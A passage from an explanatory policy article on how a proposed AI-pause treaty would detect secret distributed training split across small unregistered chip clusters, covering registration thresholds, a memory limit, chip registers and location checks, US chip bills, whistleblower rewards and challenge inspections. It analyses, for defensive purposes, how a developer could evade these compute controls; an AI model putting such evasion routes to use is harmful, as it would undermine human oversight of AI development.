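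The bandwidth test reflects the old assumption that training needs fast links. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that 25 gigabits per second is slower than the links between AI chips but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre. INTELLECT-1 and Google's run across four US regions both used connections well below that speed. The draft defines the bandwidth as a sum but does not specify which machines to count. If the sum included every machine on a network, about 420 home connections with a typical upload speed would pass the test, even if the machines had never worked together.

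The workload clause legally covers everything the other two tests miss. Three small nodes that train one model count as a single cluster, even on three continents, and their owner has to register them. But MIRI concedes that "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable". A monitor can apply the clause only after establishing that the nodes work together, which is the linking problem again. If an inspector finds a room with 16 H100s, that room is legal on its own, and its owner can deny any connection to other rooms.

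Whether the register would cover a distributed run depends on the size of each node. Covenant-72B's peers had eight B200s each. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a study by another MIRI researcher, lists the closely related GB200 at 2.25×10^15 operations per second. Eight chips of that speed equal about 18 H100s, just above the proposed threshold of 16.

| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | One node above the limit? | Position under the treaty |
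|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6×10^22 | No, 8 H100s | Needs approval; nodes covered only as a group |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8×10^23 | Yes, about 18 H100-equivalents | Needs approval; each node covered by itself |
| Pluralis-8B | 2.6×10^22 | Almost certainly not | Needs approval; nodes covered only as a group |

All three projects publicised their training, so a monitor could easily have applied the workload clause to them. A secret run with nodes the size of INTELLECT-1's would be much harder to prove.

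### How much computing stays below the limit

Suppose a cluster at the limit trains for two years at 40% utilisation:

1.58×10^16 × 0.4 × 6.3×10^7 seconds ≈ 4×10^23 FLOP

Assuming no loss of efficiency, three such clusters working together would perform 1.2×10^24 operations, which is above the ban's limit. Scher and colleagues assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which would let a single cluster reach 10^24 in two years, though they call this somewhat impractical. The same cluster would pass 10^22 in about a week, so compliance with the duty to seek approval depends largely on the honesty of people with small clusters.

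The two years come from a model of how long a training run is worth continuing. If chips, software and budgets improve quickly, a rival who starts later can finish first. The longest sensible run is:

T = 1 ÷ (growth in hardware + growth in software + growth in spending)

Rahman gives the recent rates as factors of 1.37, 3 and 3.5 per year, so this comes to 1 ÷ (0.31 + 1.10 + 1.25), or about four and a half months. Under the treaty, Rahman assumes the yearly rates would fall to 6%, 50% and 3%, which gives 1 ÷ (0.06 + 0.41 + 0.03), or about two years. By slowing progress, the treaty would give a secret run more time to be useful, so monitors would have to keep looking for longer.

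Rahman built a simulator to estimate what such runs could achieve and concluded that a determined developer could exceed the treaty's limit, and every threshold in current law, using hardware too small to require registration. Doing so would cost more, and efficiency would fall as the network grew.

The simulator's efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 replicas, and Rahman extrapolates them up to 250-fold. The study also assumes unlimited fresh training text and machines that all finish on time, which favours the evader. Covenant-72B partly tested the simulator, because its results appeared after Rahman first developed it and were better than some of its assumptions. But that run averaged only about 17 replicas, so it did not test how well hundreds would work together. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact figures very uncertain above 10^26 operations.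 The extrapolation hardly matters at the treaty's limit, because a few nodes would be enough.

### A limit on memory

The treaty's first version limited only the speed of unregistered clusters. But chips with the same speed can have very different amounts of memory, and each DiLoCo replica has to hold the whole model. A cluster could stay within the speed limit and still train a much larger model than 16 H100s could hold.

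Rahman therefore proposed a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the combined total of 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. MIRI has added this limit to the treaty, so owners would have to register a cluster that exceeds either one. Rahman estimates that the second limit lowers the largest model one unregistered cluster could train from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. The usual rule of 16 bytes per parameter gives a similar result, 80 billion.

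A developer who wanted a better model would then have to either divide the model among several clusters, which is inefficient over slow connections, or keep the model small and train it on far more text than suits its size, which wastes computation. Rahman estimates that matching the quality possible under the old rule would take about five times as many nodes.

MIRI's two publications give different figures for the added cost. Rahman's May 2026 paper puts it at roughly 50% for a run of 10^25 operations. According to MIRI's April post summarising the research, the limit "nearly doubles" the cost of secretly training frontier-scale models. The figures may apply to runs of different sizes, but neither publication explains the difference. The 50% figure is easier to rely on because Rahman states the size of run it applies to.

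Even a doubled price might not deter a government. The memory limit has a larger effect on the number of sites. A monitor would have to link five times as many fragments, but the developer would also have to arrange more purchases, buildings and staff, each of which could expose the run. The limit is therefore most useful alongside measures that look for signs of them.

### A register of chips

Under the treaty, each country would have 120 days to find its covered clusters and submit a list of their locations, chip types, quantities, serial numbers and connections. It would update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip. Broken chips would stay on the list until the technical body had certified their destruction. Monitoring of new chips would begin at the factory.

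The smallest clusters are the hardest to find. Scher and colleagues rate how useful different methods would be to a government searching its own territory:

| Method | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100 H100s | 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reporting | Very | Very | Very | Very |
| Sales records | Very | Very | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Inspections | Very | Very | Very | Somewhat |
| Satellite and aerial images | Very | Somewhat | Not rated useful | Not rated useful |
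| Undercover purchases and sales | Not rated useful | Not rated useful | Very | Very |

Compulsory reporting gets the top rating at every cluster size, but it works only if owners comply. Scher and colleagues' timetable allows two years to find clusters of 16 to 100 H100s, although the treaty sets a 120-day deadline for all of them.

Rahman argues that a register is especially effective against scattered training, because an inefficient network needs more chips than a single data centre would. This argument is good for the largest runs but weaker at 10^24 operations, where three small clusters could be enough. If a register captured 99.9% of the 15.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimated for late 2025, it would still miss about 15,700, enough for more than 300 groups of three clusters. The real gap could be larger, since Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably moved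 between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

The treaty's register also lists clusters, not individual chips. Below the limit, governments need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and notice when somebody gathers chips, so a monitor trying to link small nodes to one training run would find none of them on the register. Rahman favours a fuller register, in which owners report whenever they acquire, transfer or scrap a chip.

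### Checking where a chip is

A register is only as good as the addresses in it, and a chip could in principle help to confirm its own. In delay-based location verification, a server at a known place sends the chip a coded challenge that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip can't be farther away than:

Maximum distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

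A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres, and challenges from several servers narrow down its location. Slow connections can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer.

This is precise enough to show that a chip hasn't left a large country. It is less suited to finding one room, because each millisecond of uncertainty adds 150 kilometres. It also can't show whether chips in two towns are training the same model. But Rahman thinks location checks on most AI chips would rule out secret distributed training, because authorities could track down the nodes or would notice if many chips stopped responding. A related proposal, offline licensing, would make chips stop working unless an authority regularly renewed their licences.

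Today's chips have neither feature, and manufacturers can add them later only to chips with suitable firmware. Many chips already in use will therefore remain outside any such system until they wear out.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring some form of check on exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). By November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, congressional leaders approved it for the final version, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.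 The bill was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

Accounts differ on what the Chip Security Act requires. Its supporters say it mandates location verification, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. ZDNet Korea reports that it does not force companies to build in location tracking, and that the Commerce Department could waive some of its requirements.

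The committee's text supports the second account. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a clause that gives the department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Periodic on-site audits would qualify. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that predictable audits give an owner time to move chips before the auditors arrive. The same objection would apply to a monitor looking for small clusters.

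The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could implement them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not confirm his account.

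The act would be a limited start for compute monitoring. The committee's version covers only chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad, and its purpose is to detect smuggling. It would not reveal how many chips an American company had gathered in one place, or what anyone was computing.

### More sites, more witnesses

Like California's SB 53, the treaty protects whistleblowers, who could reveal that separate sites are part of the same training run. Governments would have to protect anyone who reported a violation in good faith, along with their family. Confidentiality agreements could not prevent such reports, and countries would offer asylum to people in danger. Scher and colleagues leave payments to whistleblowers optional because other governments might see them as bribes for their citizens to betray their country.

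Rahman recommends rewards for informants modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. By late May 2026, the Senate had passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which uses the same percentages. The bill then went to the House of Representatives. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that it would also prohibit retaliation and require an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The bill covers only reports of illegal chip exports, so an engineer who revealed an illegal training run on lawfully purchased chips would get no reward. Rahman suggests a parallel programme for unauthorised training.

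Spreading a run over more sites lets more people know about it. If each of them decides independently whether to report it, the chance of at least one report grows in the same way as the chance that random inspections find an undeclared chip. Suppose each site needs three people and each person has a 1% chance of reporting. With 20 sites, the chance of a report is 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45%. If the memory limit forces the developer to use 100 sites, the chance rises to 95%.

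The real increase would probably be smaller. One technician can look after many sites, and colleagues chosen for their loyalty don't make independent decisions. Some workers may install the machines without knowing what they are for. MIRI's post assumes a network of tens of thousands of nodes, but far fewer are needed in Rahman's later calculations, and a run just above the treaty's limit might need only a handful of people. Whistleblowing is therefore a stronger safeguard against a very large run than against the smallest banned one.

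### Following the money

Spending on chips, buildings and staff leaves financial records. Investigators could look for unexplained purchases and for companies with a common owner, as bank investigators do. Rahman expects this to work well against private companies in market economies, because the largest runs would require hardware worth billions of dollars.

Spending at the treaty's limit is much less conspicuous. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so three such clusters would have cost about $1.5 million. Many companies and universities spend that much on computers for ordinary reasons, and a government hiding a training run could also pay for it from a secret budget.

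### Challenge inspections

Under the treaty, any member country with credible information could request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. If the coalition's Executive Council agreed, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The host and the requesting country would both have to approve the inspectors.

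No country would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year. That is close to the 18 a year that Rahman cites for nuclear inspections between the United States and Russia, but small clusters are far more numerous than nuclear bases. If 1% of a country's small clusters belonged to a secret run, 20 random visits would have only an 18% chance of finding even one. Inspectors would need a tip or a suspicious purchase to guide them.

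One successful visit could solve much of the linking problem, since inspectors might identify the model and the other machines in the run from a node's logs and saved weights. Rahman recommends inspecting several suspected sites at the same time, because runs that use newer training methods can continue after losing some nodes.

The approval procedure is a more serious weakness. The Executive Council would initially consist of the United States and China, and it could authorise an inspection only if both agreed. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. MIRI's post mentions random inspections by the two countries, but the treaty's provision on challenge inspections requires credible information first.

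### How well the measures might work

Rahman rates most of these measures separately against governments and against everyone else:

| Measure | Against non-state groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
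| Financial intelligence | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |

Whistleblower programmes are least effective against states because a programme in one country can't easily reach or protect employees of another government. Rahman recommends every measure rated in the table, but rejects monitoring internet traffic as ineffective and capping bandwidth as an extreme burden on the public.

These ratings are one researcher's judgement, and nobody has tested the measures against a hidden run. The top rating for chip registers also assumes location checks that don't exist yet. Rahman expects the measures to work mainly in combination. For example, a register could limit the supply of unlisted chips, the memory limit could force a developer to use more sites, and a whistleblower could tell inspectors which ones to visit.

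### The burden on ordinary owners

Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 H100s partly to exempt hobbyists, since very few individuals own half a million dollars' worth of AI chips. But the limit is a fixed amount of computing power, so as chips get faster, fewer are needed to exceed it. One server with eight B200s already does, so a university department could have to register a single new machine.

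Registration would often mean giving up physical possession of the hardware. The treaty proposal calls for clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents to move into monitored facilities, where their owners could continue to use them remotely. It describes this as a modest restriction because many organisations already rent their computing from a cloud. The restriction might be more serious for a hospital that keeps its machines on site to protect patient records. Governments could offer owners compensation or cheap electricity.

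The limit might also have to fall. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability drops by a factor of three each year. To provide the same protection after three years, a limit of 16 H100s would have to become:

16 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 0.6 H100s

The authorities would then have to register single chips, and eventually home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. To avoid this, the treaty would restrict research that makes training more efficient, including distributed methods that would allow dangerous development outside monitored facilities. The restriction could cover improvements to DiLoCo, which companies also want for ordinary reasons such as coping with failed chips. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep the limits effective.

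### Would states consent?

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to sign such a treaty. They believe that leaders would change their minds if they took the risk of extinction seriously, and that even a 10% risk should be enough. A government that thinks the risk is much lower would have little reason to accept the treaty's restrictions.

Members would get access to AI chips, which they could not sell to countries outside the treaty. In return, most members would give up a good deal of control. The Executive Council could amend the treaty without their votes. A country that withdrew would have to remove or disable its large clusters, and other members could use sanctions, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military force against any country they believed was developing superintelligence.

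The United States and China would have vetoes, but they would also have to disclose the most. Many military and intelligence data centres probably contain more than 16 H100s. The treaty allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, although Scher and colleagues admit that other members might think this unfair. The American chip bills are meant to locate exported chips so that Congress can keep them out of China, whereas the treaty would require the United States to tell China where its own chips are.

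Under one proposal, the two countries could start with smaller steps, such as confidential annual reports on the location and capacity of their data centres and advance notice of large training runs. These would be easier to accept because they require no ban and no foreign inspectors. But they would mostly cover large sites, which satellites can already find, and would give a monitor almost no information about clusters of 16 chips.
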